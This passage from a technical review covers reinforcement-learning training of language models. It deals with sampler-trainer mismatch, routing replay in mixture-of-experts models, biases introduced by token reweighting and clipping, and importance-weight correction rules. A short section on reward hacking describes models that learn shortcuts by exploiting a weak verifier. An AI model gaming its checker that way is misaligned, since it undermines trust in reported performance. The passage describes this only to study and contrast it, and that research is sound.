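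An older form of routing replay records the trainer's choices of experts before the first update and reuses them in later ones. It addresses only the routing changes that updates cause, so it has no effect when there is one update per batch. R3 still removes routing differences between the sampler and the trainer in that case. Both problems matter because, as Zheng and colleagues show, a token's importance weight depends partly on which experts are chosen. A change of expert can alter that weight even if the model's parameters have barely changed.

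In Ma and colleagues' test, replay lengthened a training step by about 3% and needed a few extra gigabytes of ordinary memory per machine, but the records grow with the number of tokens and layers. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a production training framework with R3, reports that replaying the records adds little overhead but carrying them adds a lot. Agents that use tools over many turns add more work because the records must stay aligned with text that the system assembles from several pieces. *T1* (2026), a system for training agents that work in a computer terminal, needed custom code to capture the choices, align them across turns and handle missing records.

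Replay reproduces only the choice of experts. The inputs to each layer, the router scores and the weights given to the experts may still differ (*Stale but Stable*, 2026). Estimates of the remaining mismatch vary with the measure and the system. *Relax* (2026) found that R3 reduced the average gap in log-probability by about 38%. Zhu and colleagues combined replay with three other corrections, and 27–56% of the original difference remained. Much of that came from the trainer alone, so better alignment of the sampler can't remove it. With the experts fixed, two runs of the same trainer on the same answers differed by 53% of the usual gap between trainer and sampler.

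Even when the remaining mismatch is no larger than a dense model's, training can still collapse, as it did with Qwen3-1.7B, which is dense. But a large mismatch does not always lead to collapse. In the experiments with Relax, the reward followed the same course with and without replay. How much mismatch remains matters less than whether it stays small as training continues.

Replay also changes what the model learns. Once the weights have moved, the current router might prefer an expert that the sampler did not use, and the fixed route prevents that expert from receiving a gradient. *PR2* (2026) raises this objection to the older form of replay and proposes predicting the routes instead. *Router Drift Control* (2026) shows that replaying the sampler's routes gives a different gradient from the current policy's own routing, and proposes filtering out tokens according to how their routing has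 changed. The objection matters less with one update per batch and no staleness, because the sampler and trainer then differ only through rounding and either choice of expert is about equally justified. It matters more in asynchronous training, where the recorded routes may come from a model several updates old.

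## Why does the mismatch grow when the weights are copied at every step?

The training system copies the trainer's new weights into the sampler before each batch of answers, so the two engines begin every step with identical weights. Yet in MoE models their disagreement often grows during training, whereas it should stay about the same size if rounding were the only cause. *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the disagreement as the standard deviation of the mismatch ratio over all tokens in a training step. It rose from 0.0142 to 0.0266 during a GRPO run of the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B.

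Copying the weights can't stop the mismatch from growing, because the engines produce the error again each time they process text. The mismatch grows because training moves the weights towards values that amplify rounding differences more. *Beyond Precision* hypothesizes that the weights reach sharply curved regions of the loss late in training, but it leaves the mechanism open. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the report on the trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, had already treated the mismatch as compounding from step to step.

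Dong and colleagues reason that errors in random directions would mostly cancel over hundreds of steps, so they looked for a bias in the objective that pushes the weights in the same direction at every step.

### An extra term in the objective

Leave clipping aside, and let $X_{i,t}$ be the amount that one token contributes to the GRPO objective:

$$X_{i,t}=\frac{\rho_{i,t}A_i}{G\,|y_i|}$$

The intended objective $J$ is the expected sum of these contributions when the trainer's old policy writes the answers. In practice the sampler writes them. Importance sampling can express the sampler's average as an average over the trainer's policy, with each token weighted by the inverse mismatch ratio $1/k_{i,t}$, the sampler's probability divided by the trainer's:

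$$J'=\mathbb{E}_{\text{sampler}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}X_{i,t}\Big]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\text{trainer}}\Big[\sum_{i,t}\frac{X_{i,t}}{k_{i,t}}\Big]$$

Over the trainer's own choices, the inverse ratio averages exactly 1, since $\sum_a\pi(a)\frac{\mu(a)}{\pi(a)}=\sum_a\mu(a)=1$. The difference between the two objectives is therefore a covariance:

$$J'-J\approx\sum_{i,t}\mathbb{E}_{\text{trainer}}\Big[X_{i,t}\Big(\frac{1}{k_{i,t}}-1\Big)\Big]=\sum_{i,t}\text{Cov}_{\text{trainer}}\Big(X_{i,t},\frac{1}{k_{i,t}}\Big)$$

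The result is approximate, partly because an answer's advantage depends on the other answers in its group. Weighting each token only by its own ratio also leaves out the sampler's influence on the text before that token.

To see what the covariance measures, suppose that in a small batch the trainer gives each of four possible tokens a probability of 0.25. Tokens A and B lead to right answers with an advantage of 1, and C and D lead to wrong answers with an advantage of −1. The last row gives the average contribution just before the first update, without the constant $G|y_i|$.

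| Token | Advantage | Trainer | Sampler 1 | Sampler 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| C | −1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| D | −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average contribution | | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The two samplers differ from the trainer by the same amount, with inverse ratios of 1.2, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.8. With Sampler 1, the high ratio falls on a good token and the low ratio on a bad one, which gives a covariance of 0.10 and adds to the objective. With Sampler 2, both ratios fall on good tokens, so their effects cancel and add nothing to the objective.

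According to Dong and colleagues, training then favours tokens that the sampler overrates when they occur in good answers, and disfavours them when they occur in bad ones. The formula shows that the update's direction is biased, but not that this bias increases the mismatch. For token A, the bias brings the trainer closer to the sampler. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that the gap doesn't close because the next copy of the weights also moves the sampler, so the trainer is pulled towards a target that moves with it.

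The same reasoning applies when an algorithm changes token weights on purpose. If it multiplies each token's contribution $X_{i,t}$ by a factor $\phi_{i,t}$, it adds $\mathbb{E}[\sum X_{i,t}(\phi_{i,t}-1)]$ to the objective. Clipping is the special case where $\phi$ is 0 for clipped tokens and 1 for the rest. Part of the added term may only rescale the whole objective. The rest depends on which tokens receive more weight. If that depends on their probability, the update is biased toward likely or unlikely tokens for reasons unrelated to solving the problem.

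### How this differs from reward hacking

Dong and colleagues call this effect *objective-level hacking*, by analogy with reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by exploiting a weakness in the checker. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* describes reward hacking in tasks where a model has to infer a general rule. Training with a checker that tested only whether the outputs were correct led models to adopt shortcuts. The shortcuts disappeared when the checker also required the answer to hold in logically equivalent versions of the task.

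Objective-level hacking can happen even with a perfect checker. Every answer gets the reward it deserves, but the algorithm divides the resulting credit among the tokens in a distorted way, which a better checker would not fix. The symptoms also differ, because a model that exploits a checker can keep earning high rewards while its real ability declines, whereas in the collapses described here the reward itself falls. "Hacking" is a loose word for this, since the gradient contains the extra term from the start and the model doesn't have to discover anything.

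### Experiments that change the rate of growth

Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on the DAPO mathematics problems, with vLLM as the sampler and Megatron as the trainer. Each step used 16 answers to each of 128 problems, and each answer could be up to about 8,000 tokens long. They made four updates per batch.

The first experiment compared ordinary GRPO with GRPO plus truncated importance sampling. This correction changes only the token weights in the loss, not the engines, so it can affect the mismatch only through the model updates. With it, the mismatch grew much more slowly, entropy fell more slowly and validation accuracy improved. The bias from sampling with the inference engine while computing gradients with the training engine therefore appears to contribute to the growth.

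The mismatch still grew after the correction. Between gradient steps 20 and 900 of the corrected run, the two engines' probabilities became less correlated, and the sampler's probabilities began to cluster at particular values. Dong and colleagues reproduced such clusters by converting random logits into probabilities in BF16. The clusters appeared at nearly the same values with every random seed, so this part of the rounding error is systematic. In the simulation, the ratio between the BF16 and FP32 probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.0048, about a third of the real run's initial mismatch. *Ring-Zero* (2026), a report on another trillion-parameter model, describes a remedy for such errors. Computing the output layer and the softmax inside attention in FP32 eliminated sudden spikes in that model's loss.

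The second set of runs varied the strength of clipping. Dong and colleagues kept the lower limit at 0.2 and set the upper one to 0.28, 0.24 or 0.2, where a smaller value means stronger clipping. The mismatch grew faster with stronger clipping, even though clipping is meant to stabilise training. For comparison, they also used Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng, Liu and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper of the same name. GSPO gives all tokens in an answer the same weight and clips whole answers.

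| Clipping | Clipped at step 4 | At step 200 | At step 400 | Growth of the mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, upper limit 0.28 | 0.15% | 0.12% | 0.13% | Slowest of the three |
| Tokens, upper limit 0.24 | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.28% | Faster |
| Tokens, upper limit 0.20 | 0.24% | 0.26% | 0.35% | Fastest |
| Whole answers (GSPO) | 15.3% | 12.0% | 8.5% | No abnormal growth |

The effect of clipping probably depends on which kind of token it removes. It can't depend on the amount of clipping, because GSPO discarded far more data than any of the token-level runs. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO mostly clipped tokens with probabilities below about 0.15. Token-level clipping thus mainly reduces the influence of unlikely tokens, while GSPO drops likely and unlikely tokens together.

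To test this directly, Dong and colleagues started from the stable GSPO setup and gave a weight of 1.2, 2 or 3 to tokens whose probability under the trainer was below 0.1, keeping all other tokens at a weight of 1. The mismatch started to grow again at all three weights, and it grew faster at higher weights. The model's performance deteriorated and did not recover.

Lowering the weight to 0 removes unlikely tokens from the loss altogether, and the mismatch grew in that run too. The cause therefore can't simply be that unlikely tokens get too much weight. It also can't simply be that the updates become too large, because a weight of 3 adds gradient from these tokens and a weight of 0 removes it.

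### Bias and variance

Unequal weights could do harm by pushing the updates in a consistent wrong direction, or just by making them noisier. To separate these two effects, Dong and colleagues multiplied each token's contribution in the GSPO run by an independent random number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. These numbers were unrelated to the token's probability or advantage, so their covariance with the token's contribution was zero. With this noise added, the mismatch did not grow abnormally.

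The 20% reweighting made the mismatch grow and the random weights did not, although the random weights were at least twice as spread out. When some tokens have a weight of 1.2 and the rest a weight of 1, the standard deviation of the weights is at most 0.1, whatever the proportions. Random errors also cancel within each update. Averaging over a million tokens shrinks noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.0002, while a 20% preference for unlikely tokens stays at 20% and pushes in the same direction at the next step.

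Dong and colleagues conclude that the mismatch grows mainly because of bias rather than variance. Their experiment supports this for mild, independent noise, but the variance in real training can be much larger. Yu and colleagues measured mismatch ratios in an MoE model after reinforcement learning and found that the average of the squared ratio exceeded 22, compared with 1.04 for the random weights in Dong and colleagues' experiment. Multiplying the loss by the exact ratios would therefore add noise dominated by a few very large weights, which Dong and colleagues' experiment did not test.

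Zheng, Liu and colleagues do blame variance, attributing GRPO's collapses to noisy token-level weights whose effects accumulate over long answers. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (2026) presents a method for reducing gradient variance, which also kept the divergence between sampler and trainer low and prolonged stable training. Its success could be due to less bias, less variance or both, so it isn't clear evidence against Dong and colleagues. Under a mismatch, a baseline changes the expected update as well as the variance. Marek and Ryabinin note that a baseline equal to the expected reward after each piece of text would remove the pull towards the sampler on average.

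### The feedback loop

Dong and colleagues propose that the mismatch, once it has started to grow, feeds its own growth. The loop begins with unlikely tokens, whose mismatch ratios vary most. Yu and colleagues give the exact relation:

$$k-1=(1-p)\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$$

Here $p$ is the trainer's probability for the token and $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the two engines' log-odds. Dong and colleagues found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on how confident the model is, so if this size increases, the effective weights of unlikely tokens become more distorted, while those of near-certain tokens barely change. According to them, this distortion biases the objective further and makes the mismatch grow again.

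They also observed that the average mismatch ratio of unlikely tokens fell steadily below 1 during training. They attribute this to *survival bias*. A token is less likely to appear in the data if the sampler gives it a lower probability than the trainer does. Suppose the trainer gives two rare tokens a probability of 0.01 each, while the sampler gives them 0.015 and 0.005. The sampler draws the first token three times as often as the second, so the average sampler probability of the drawn tokens is 0.0125, higher than the trainer's 0.01.

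This selection effect doesn't fully explain the measured fall. In the example, the mismatch ratios are 0.67 and 2, and their average over the draws is still exactly 1. The average can fall below 1 only if the sampler assigns more total probability than the trainer does to the tokens to which the trainer assigns low probability. Dong and colleagues present their proof, which concerns the inverse ratio, as only a partial explanation.

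The loop is meant to explain why a collapse is hard to undo. Zheng, Liu and colleagues had reported that returning to an earlier checkpoint did not help, even when they adjusted the clipping range, allowed longer answers or changed the prompts. Dong and colleagues likewise could not prevent a collapse by returning to earlier checkpoints or using different data. They argue that the mismatch grows for some time before the reward falls, so an earlier checkpoint may look healthy but already contain weights that amplify rounding errors. Early in the reweighted runs, the mismatch did rise noticeably before entropy or the gradient norm looked abnormal.

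But a restarted run might also collapse without any feedback loop, because the original cause is still present if the engines and the objective are the same. A better test is to restart from a late checkpoint and remove or weaken the suspected cause. Zhu and colleagues came close to this when they avoided a collapse by adding four corrections from step 200. At least in that run, the damage was still reversible at that step.

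### How strong is the causal evidence?

The reweighting experiments are the best evidence for Dong and colleagues' account because the researchers set the weights themselves, tried several strengths and included a control with random weights. The experiments show that unequal token weights can make the mismatch grow in this model, but not that the same process causes most ordinary collapses.

The evidence for the intermediate steps is weaker. To detect the spurious signal, Dong and colleagues tracked the sum of $A_i(\phi_{i,t}-1)$ over all tokens. With a weight of 2 for unlikely tokens, this is the sum of those tokens' advantages. This sum rose during the reweighted run, with no comparable rise in the original GSPO run, which suggests that unlikely tokens became more typical of good answers than of bad ones. The extra weight would encourage this, but the sum and the mismatch rose over the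 same period, so their correlation doesn't show that one caused the other. The feedback from mismatch to bias is also an inference, since none of these experiments held one fixed while changing the other.

GSPO also learns from the sampler's answers without correcting for the mismatch, so the covariance term derived above should be present there too. Yet the mismatch did not grow abnormally in the stable GSPO run. Perhaps the initial bias is too weak to start the process without token-level clipping. But clipping isn't always necessary. The MoE run in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* collapsed with plain REINFORCE and one update per batch, so there seems to be more than one way for training to collapse.

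Dong and colleagues' measure of the mismatch also complicates the comparison. It is the standard deviation of the ratios, which can rise merely because the model generates more unlikely tokens, whose ratios vary more. Entropy rose sharply in the runs that gave unlikely tokens extra weight, so some of the measured growth in those runs may reflect a different mix of tokens instead of a larger mismatch on each token. A change in the mix can't explain the ordinary GRPO run, where the mismatch grew while entropy fell. Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing tokens of equal entropy.

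Clipping strength could be confounded with the size of the updates, because stronger clipping discards more gradient. In *Beyond Precision*, reducing the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the growth of the mismatch. If stronger clipping affected the mismatch only by making updates smaller, it should also slow the growth, but Dong and colleagues found that the mismatch grew faster with stronger clipping.

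Apart from its effect on unlikely tokens, clipping may matter because it changes the balance between rewards for good answers and penalties for bad ones. The upper limit affects only good answers, so lowering it gives more relative weight to the penalties, which can destabilise training. Qi, Zhou and colleagues stabilised a 1.5-billion-parameter model by blocking updates to a token only when it was in a bad answer and its probability had already fallen at least 0.5 below the sampler's value. The blocked updates made up no more than 0.5% of the total. An experiment to separate the two explanations would have to vary the clipping of unlikely tokens while keeping the balance between good and bad answers constant.

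Less clipping is not always better. When Qi, Zhou and colleagues used importance weights without any clipping or masking, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Their successful mask also weights tokens unequally, because it can only affect tokens to which the sampler gave a probability of at least 0.5. So unequal weights don't always increase the mismatch, and their effect must depend on which tokens they affect and in which direction.

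Experiments with a 104-billion-parameter MoE model in *Ring-Zero* are also hard to reconcile with the clipping result. DAPO, which has the higher upper clipping limit, was less stable than GRPO, and CISPO, which caps token weights but keeps every token's gradient, was the least stable. *Ring-Zero* attributes this to DAPO and CISPO amplifying the gradients of unlikely tokens. That explanation agrees with Dong and colleagues' reweighting experiments but not with their clipping runs. However, the ranking describes entropy collapse and general instability, not specifically the growth of the mismatch.

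Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments on one MoE model, using mathematics problems and A100 GPUs, which they describe as having relatively low numerical precision. Other hardware or kernels might change both the initial mismatch and its growth. They later repeated the main comparisons on a dense 7-billion-parameter model, also on A100s. Truncated importance sampling and GSPO again reduced the growth, and tripling the weight of unlikely tokens again caused growth and worse performance. But in the ordinary dense run, the mismatch rose only about 2%, from 0.01059 to 0.01081, compared with 88% in the MoE model over the same number of gradient steps. Dong and colleagues suggest that the mismatch has more room to grow in an MoE model because the choice of experts can change. The two runs also used different data and differently trained models, so architecture may not explain the whole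 difference.

### Advice on reweighting tokens

Dong and colleagues advise designers to treat any rule that gives tokens different weights as a possible source of bias, even one meant to stabilise training. For MoE models, they consider it safer to act on whole answers, for example by clipping them as GSPO does or by removing repetitive ones from the data. They expect routing replay and batch-invariant kernels to help as well, because a smaller initial mismatch makes the feedback loop less likely to start early.

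Following this advice strictly would mean giving up some useful methods. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that giving unlikely tokens more weight improved reasoning accuracy on every model tested, including the dense Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Qi, Zhou and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned faster, and training stayed stable, when they removed both clipping limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1. When they removed only the lower limit, the model improved quickly at first and then declined. The literature review in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) cites findings that unlikely tokens help exploration, but also that their large gradients can outweigh those of other tokens.

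The risk is probably smaller in dense models, where the mismatch grew little without reweighting. In an MoE model, a designer who wants to favour certain tokens should compare two otherwise identical runs, one with the new rule and one without, and continue both well beyond the first gains in accuracy. Plotting the mismatch separately for likely and unlikely tokens would help, because an average over all tokens can rise just because the model has begun to write less predictable text.

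## How well do importance weights correct the objective?

Truncated importance sampling slowed the growth of the mismatch in Dong and colleagues' runs but did not stop it, perhaps because it only partly corrects the objective. For long answers, exact weights vary too much to be usable, so practical methods approximate them. These methods differ in how much error they leave and where.

### The token-level objective as an approximation

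Training aims to raise the expected reward of whole answers, yet the usual algorithms add up separate terms for single tokens. Zheng and colleagues worked out when this is justified. Let $w_t=k_t\rho_t$ be a token's full importance weight, the current trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. The exact gradient multiplies every token's score by the product of all the weights in the answer. The token-level gradient multiplies each score by that token's own weight:

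$$\text{exact: }\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\,\Big(\prod_s w_s\Big)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\Big]\qquad\quad\text{token-level: }\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\Big]$$

To compare them, write each weight as $1+\delta_t$. Then

$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)=1+\sum_t\delta_t+\text{products of two or more }\delta\text{s}.$$

If the deviations are small, their products are negligible, and the gradient of the remaining sum is exactly the token-level gradient. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the answer-level one.

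The sum is close to the product only if the deviations are small in total over the whole answer, as well as at each token. For an answer of 1,000 tokens with a weight of 1.0001 each, adding the deviations to 1 gives 1.100, and multiplying the weights gives 1.105. With the weight of 1.001 from the earlier example, the sum is 2.0 and the product is 2.7.

Each weight is the product of the mismatch ratio and the update ratio, so the approximation holds only while both mismatch and staleness are small. The importance weight is part of the approximate objective, so leaving it out changes what the algorithm optimises. Clipping helps stabilise training by keeping the update ratio near 1. In MoE models, routing replay helps by bringing the weights closer to 1, but it also changes the policy that the trainer optimises.

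### Which combinations remained stable

Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas with MiniRL, a deliberately simple algorithm that combines REINFORCE with a group-average baseline, token-level importance weights capped at 5, and clipping based on the update ratio. They trained a model derived from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on 4,096 mathematics problems, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens and 1,024 answers per update. They deliberately made the mismatch large by using 8-bit numbers in the sampler and BF16 in the trainer. In the table, "trainer's routes" means the older form of replay, which reuses the trainer's expert choices from before the first update. "Sampler's routes" means R3.

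| Updates per batch | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Importance weights, with or without the sampler's routes | No importance weights, with or without the sampler's routes |
| 2 | Weights, clipping and either form of replay; the trainer's routes scored higher | Leaving out clipping or replay |
| 4 | Weights, clipping and the sampler's routes | Leaving out clipping or replay; using the trainer's routes |
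| 8 | Weights, clipping and the sampler's routes | Using the trainer's routes |

With one update per batch there is no staleness, so the first row shows the effect of the mismatch between the engines. Without importance weights, entropy dropped sharply and training soon collapsed. Replaying the sampler's routes reduced the KL divergence between the engines but did not prevent that collapse or improve the runs with weights.

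This contradicts Ma and colleagues, whose runs with replay and no importance weights stayed stable. Zheng and colleagues point out that those runs lasted at most 180 steps and used a 16-bit sampler. The difference in sampler precision could explain much of the disagreement. Replay removes most of the mismatch when routing causes most of it, but it can't remove the errors that an 8-bit sampler introduces inside each expert.

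One result fits the theory less well. GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, which makes tokens in long answers count for less and so breaks the first-order approximation. Adding this division to MiniRL lowered the benchmark scores, but training remained stable. Whether a wrong objective causes collapse therefore depends on the kind of error.

With two updates per batch, the trainer's routes worked better than the sampler's, probably because they leave the policy unchanged during the first update. With more updates, the sampler's routes worked better, apparently because the benefit of keeping the weights close to 1 outweighed the harm of distorting the policy. All the stable runs reached similar peak scores, regardless of the number of updates per batch.

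### One weight per token or one per answer

Li and Liu (2025) apply the importance sampling identity to whole answers instead of single tokens, and prove that weighting each answer by the product of its token weights gives an unbiased gradient. But the product has high variance.

Suppose the two engines' log-probabilities differ by independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02 per token. A single token's weight is then usually within about 2% of 1. Over a 10,000-token answer, the errors add up to a log-ratio with a standard deviation of $0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2$. An answer whose log-ratio is one standard deviation above the mean has a weight about 55 times that of an answer one standard deviation below it. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effective sample size is $e^{-4}$, or 1.8%, of the actual number of answers, so a batch of 1,024 answers is equivalent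 to about 19 equally weighted ones. For 1,000-token answers, the effective sample size is 67% of the actual number.

Real errors have heavier tails than this, at least in MoE models. *Beyond Precision* considers uncapped weights impractical for long answers at either level.

Token-level weights avoid most of this noise, but they leave the text before each token uncorrected, which causes a bias that can grow with length. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, gives this bias as proportional to the largest divergence at any token times the square of the answer's length. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate that under the classical bound, the error could be as large as 1,677 for 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token, although the reward never exceeds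 1. Their own bounds are much tighter. The best one gives 4.1 under somewhat stronger assumptions, which is still more than the highest possible reward, so the theory offers little assurance at this length. These are worst cases, and token-level weights may do far better in practice.

Limiting the weight of a whole answer creates a different bias, against long answers, which Li calls the "length trap". If every token had a ratio of 1.1, a 10-token answer would have a weight of 2.6 and a 100-token answer a weight of about 13,780, so a fixed threshold would keep the first and reject the second. In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others below, but their spread has a similar effect. With the normal errors from the example above, a rule that keeps only answers with weights between 0.5 and 2 would accept about 70% of 1,000-token answers but only 17% of 10,000-token ones. Yu and colleagues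 tried these limits on an MoE model whose answers averaged about 300 tokens, and the limits rejected 95% of the answers.

Li's remedy is to keep an answer only if the geometric mean of its token ratios, which does not grow with length, is very close to 1, for example between 0.999 and 1.001. But an average can hide an extreme token. If the trainer gives one token in a 10,000-token answer a thousandth of the sampler's probability, and both engines assign the same probabilities to the rest, the geometric mean is 0.9993 and the answer passes. Li therefore recommends combining this filter with capped token weights. The exact-sampler experiments in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* also favoured combining the answer and token levels.

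### Rules for limiting the weights

The table lists the main rules in use. $K$ is the product of the mismatch ratios over an answer, and the numbers are typical settings or those used in the experiments below.

| Method | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| TIS | Token weight $\min(k,C)$, often with $C=2$ | Keeps every token but limits its influence |
| TIS on answers | Weight $\min(K,C)$ for all tokens in the answer | Also corrects the preceding text, while keeping every answer |
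| MIS on answers | Weight $K$ if $K$ is within limits, otherwise 0 | Answers with extreme weights may be garbage |
| IcePop | Weight $k$ if $0.5\le k\le5$, otherwise 0 | Strong disagreement on a token makes its gradient mostly noise |
| KPop | Weight $k$ unless a KL divergence between the engines exceeds a threshold | A fixed range for $k$ falls mainly on unlikely tokens |
| GSPO | One update ratio per answer, with clipping of whole answers | The reward belongs to the whole answer |
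| Trust region masking | Drop the answer if the KL divergence at any token exceeds $\delta$ | One bad token affects all the text after it |
| DPPO | Drop a token if its probability has moved more than $\delta$ from the sampler's and the update would move it further | Limits the probability moved instead of the ratio |
| Calibrated importance sampling | Token weight $\min(k,1+\lambda(1-p))$ | Treats equal disagreement in odds alike at every confidence level |

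Capping an extreme weight limits how much a token or answer counts, on the assumption that it is still informative, whereas masking drops it on the assumption that it is mostly noise. For whole answers, Li advises capping when the data are clean and the mismatch is moderate, and masking when high-weight answers are likely to be garbage.

IcePop masks individual tokens whose importance ratio falls above or below a set range. *Every Step Evolves*, which describes its use in training Ring-1T, justifies this by saying that the mismatch tends to compound in MoE models. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a model trained with reinforcement learning on 480 GPUs, calls two-sided masking critical because the mismatch could otherwise crash a run several days into training. The INTELLECT-3 team also discarded an entire answer if the ratio at any token fell below 0.00001. *InftyThink+* (2026) reports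 that adding IcePop to GRPO, with no other change, made training for long-context reasoning substantially more stable.

KPop replaces the fixed range with a KL divergence that compares only two outcomes, the sampled token and anything else. The formula is simple but easy to get wrong in code. In Yu and colleagues' runs, 16.5% of tokens had a probability of exactly 1 in both engines after rounding. For these tokens, computing the formula in single precision produced an undefined value, which the software treated as a violation. These and similar cases caused KPop to mask about 22% of tokens, compared with 0.45% in a double-precision version.

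GSPO does not correct for the sampler, so any protection it gives against the mismatch must come from treating all tokens in an answer equally.

### Limits on probability instead of ratios

The last three rules in the table address the same weakness of ratios. A ratio measures how much a token's probability changed relative to its starting value, which can differ greatly from how much the model's behaviour changed. Qi, Zhou and colleagues give two examples. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and clipping blocks the update, although only about 1% of the probability mass has moved. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, just inside the usual lower limit of 0.8, so clipping allows the update although 19% of the probability mass has moved.

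A standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the sampler is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. It equals half the average of $|w-1|$ over tokens drawn from the sampler, where $w$ is the importance weight. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) explains that $|w-1|/2$ for one sampled token is therefore a single-sample estimate of this distance. Clipping relies on this estimate for every update, but the estimate is very noisy when the vocabulary contains many unlikely tokens.

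Qi, Zhou and colleagues' method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), estimates the distance more directly. In its simplest version, it compares the probabilities that the sampler and the current trainer give the sampled token. It drops the token's gradient if two conditions hold:

- The difference between the two probabilities exceeds $\delta$.
- The update would increase the difference, because the answer was good and the ratio is already above 1, or the answer was bad and the ratio is below 1.

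The second condition, which clipping also has, lets the trainer undo earlier changes. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) describes the first condition as a limit on the absolute shift in probability, whereas PPO limits the relative shift. A more elaborate version also compares the sampler's 20 most probable tokens, but it performed about as well as the simple version.

DPPO measures change from the sampler's probability, so its limit covers both mismatch and staleness. When Qi, Zhou and colleagues measured change from the trainer's old probability instead, the mismatch grew and training collapsed. Measuring from the sampler's probability also avoids recomputing the old probabilities, which they estimate saves about 25% of training compute. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DPPO without routing replay outperformed GRPO and another baseline, both of which used it.

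Studies still disagree about which policy to measure change from. MiniRL measures it from the trainer's old policy. It was stable in Zheng and colleagues' runs on an MoE model, but collapsed when Qi, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly trained a dense 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems. In the exact-sampler experiments described earlier, however, clipping relative to the sampler's probability pushed many tokens in the wrong direction. This problem probably affects DPPO less, because DPPO uses the absolute difference in probability. Engine noise on an unlikely token can produce a large ratio while hardly changing that difference.

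Neither clipping nor DPPO's mask blocks every extreme weight. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001, the trainer gives it 0.9, and the answer is bad. The ratio is 900, and the update would reduce it, so both rules let the update through with 900 times the normal weight. Li and colleagues identify this weakness in clipping. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, adding clipping to token-level importance weights widened the gap between the sampler and the trainer and lowered the test score.

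Their alternative, trust region masking, discards the whole answer if the KL divergence between sampler and trainer is too large at any token. They argue that dropping only those tokens is not enough, because the two policies still differ as much as before and the theoretical guarantee requires them to be close everywhere. By their own analysis, though, dropping whole answers doesn't restore the guarantee either. The guarantee applies only if the policies are close on all text that the sampler can produce, and in that case the mask removes nothing.

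The mask can still help in practice by removing the noisiest answers, and the share of answers that pass shows whether the policies are close enough. Li and colleagues recommend keeping this share above 70%. In their experiments, training stayed stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the largest divergence in an answer or 0.001 on the average. Limits twice as loose failed separately but worked together, presumably because the first catches extreme tokens and the second catches many small differences. The limit on the largest divergence also rejects long answers more often. If one token in 10,000 violates it at random, 90% of 1,000-token answers pass but only 37% of 10,000-token ones.

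### Calibrated importance sampling

Yu and colleagues look for a better place to cut off large token weights. Their method, calibrated importance sampling, builds on the relation given earlier between the mismatch ratio $k$, the trainer's probability $p$ and the difference in log-odds $\varepsilon$, which they call the displacement. Rearranged, it reads

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}.$$

If the trainer's odds are twice the sampler's, so that $\varepsilon=\ln 2$, the ratio is $0.9+0.1\times2=1.1$ for a token with $p=0.9$ and $0.1+0.9\times2=1.9$ for one with $p=0.1$. A fixed cap of 1.5 affects only the second token, although the two engines' odds differ by the same factor for both.

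This would be reasonable if engines disagreed more about uncertain tokens, so Yu and colleagues measured the displacement $\varepsilon$. They had vLLM generate about 12 million tokens with the MoE model Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and recomputed the probabilities in a separate training engine. Among tokens whose stored probabilities were precise enough, the typical size of $\varepsilon$ varied across confidence levels by a factor of 1.3, while that of $\log k$ varied by a factor of 115. In logs from actual training runs, which used two other engines, the factors were 1.8 to 2.7 for $\varepsilon$ and 150 to 220 for $\log k$. The displacement therefore depends somewhat on confidence, but far less than the ratio $k$ does.

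The method limits $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $1+\lambda$ for every token. Putting this limit into the identity gives the cap on the weight:

$$p+(1-p)(1+\lambda)=1+\lambda(1-p).$$

With the default $\lambda=2.3$, the cap is 3.07 at $p=0.1$ and 1.23 at $p=0.9$. Both caps allow the trainer's odds for the token to reach 3.3 times the sampler's. A fixed cap of 2 would allow 11 times the sampler's odds for the confident token ($p=0.9$) but only 2.1 times for the uncertain one ($p=0.1$).

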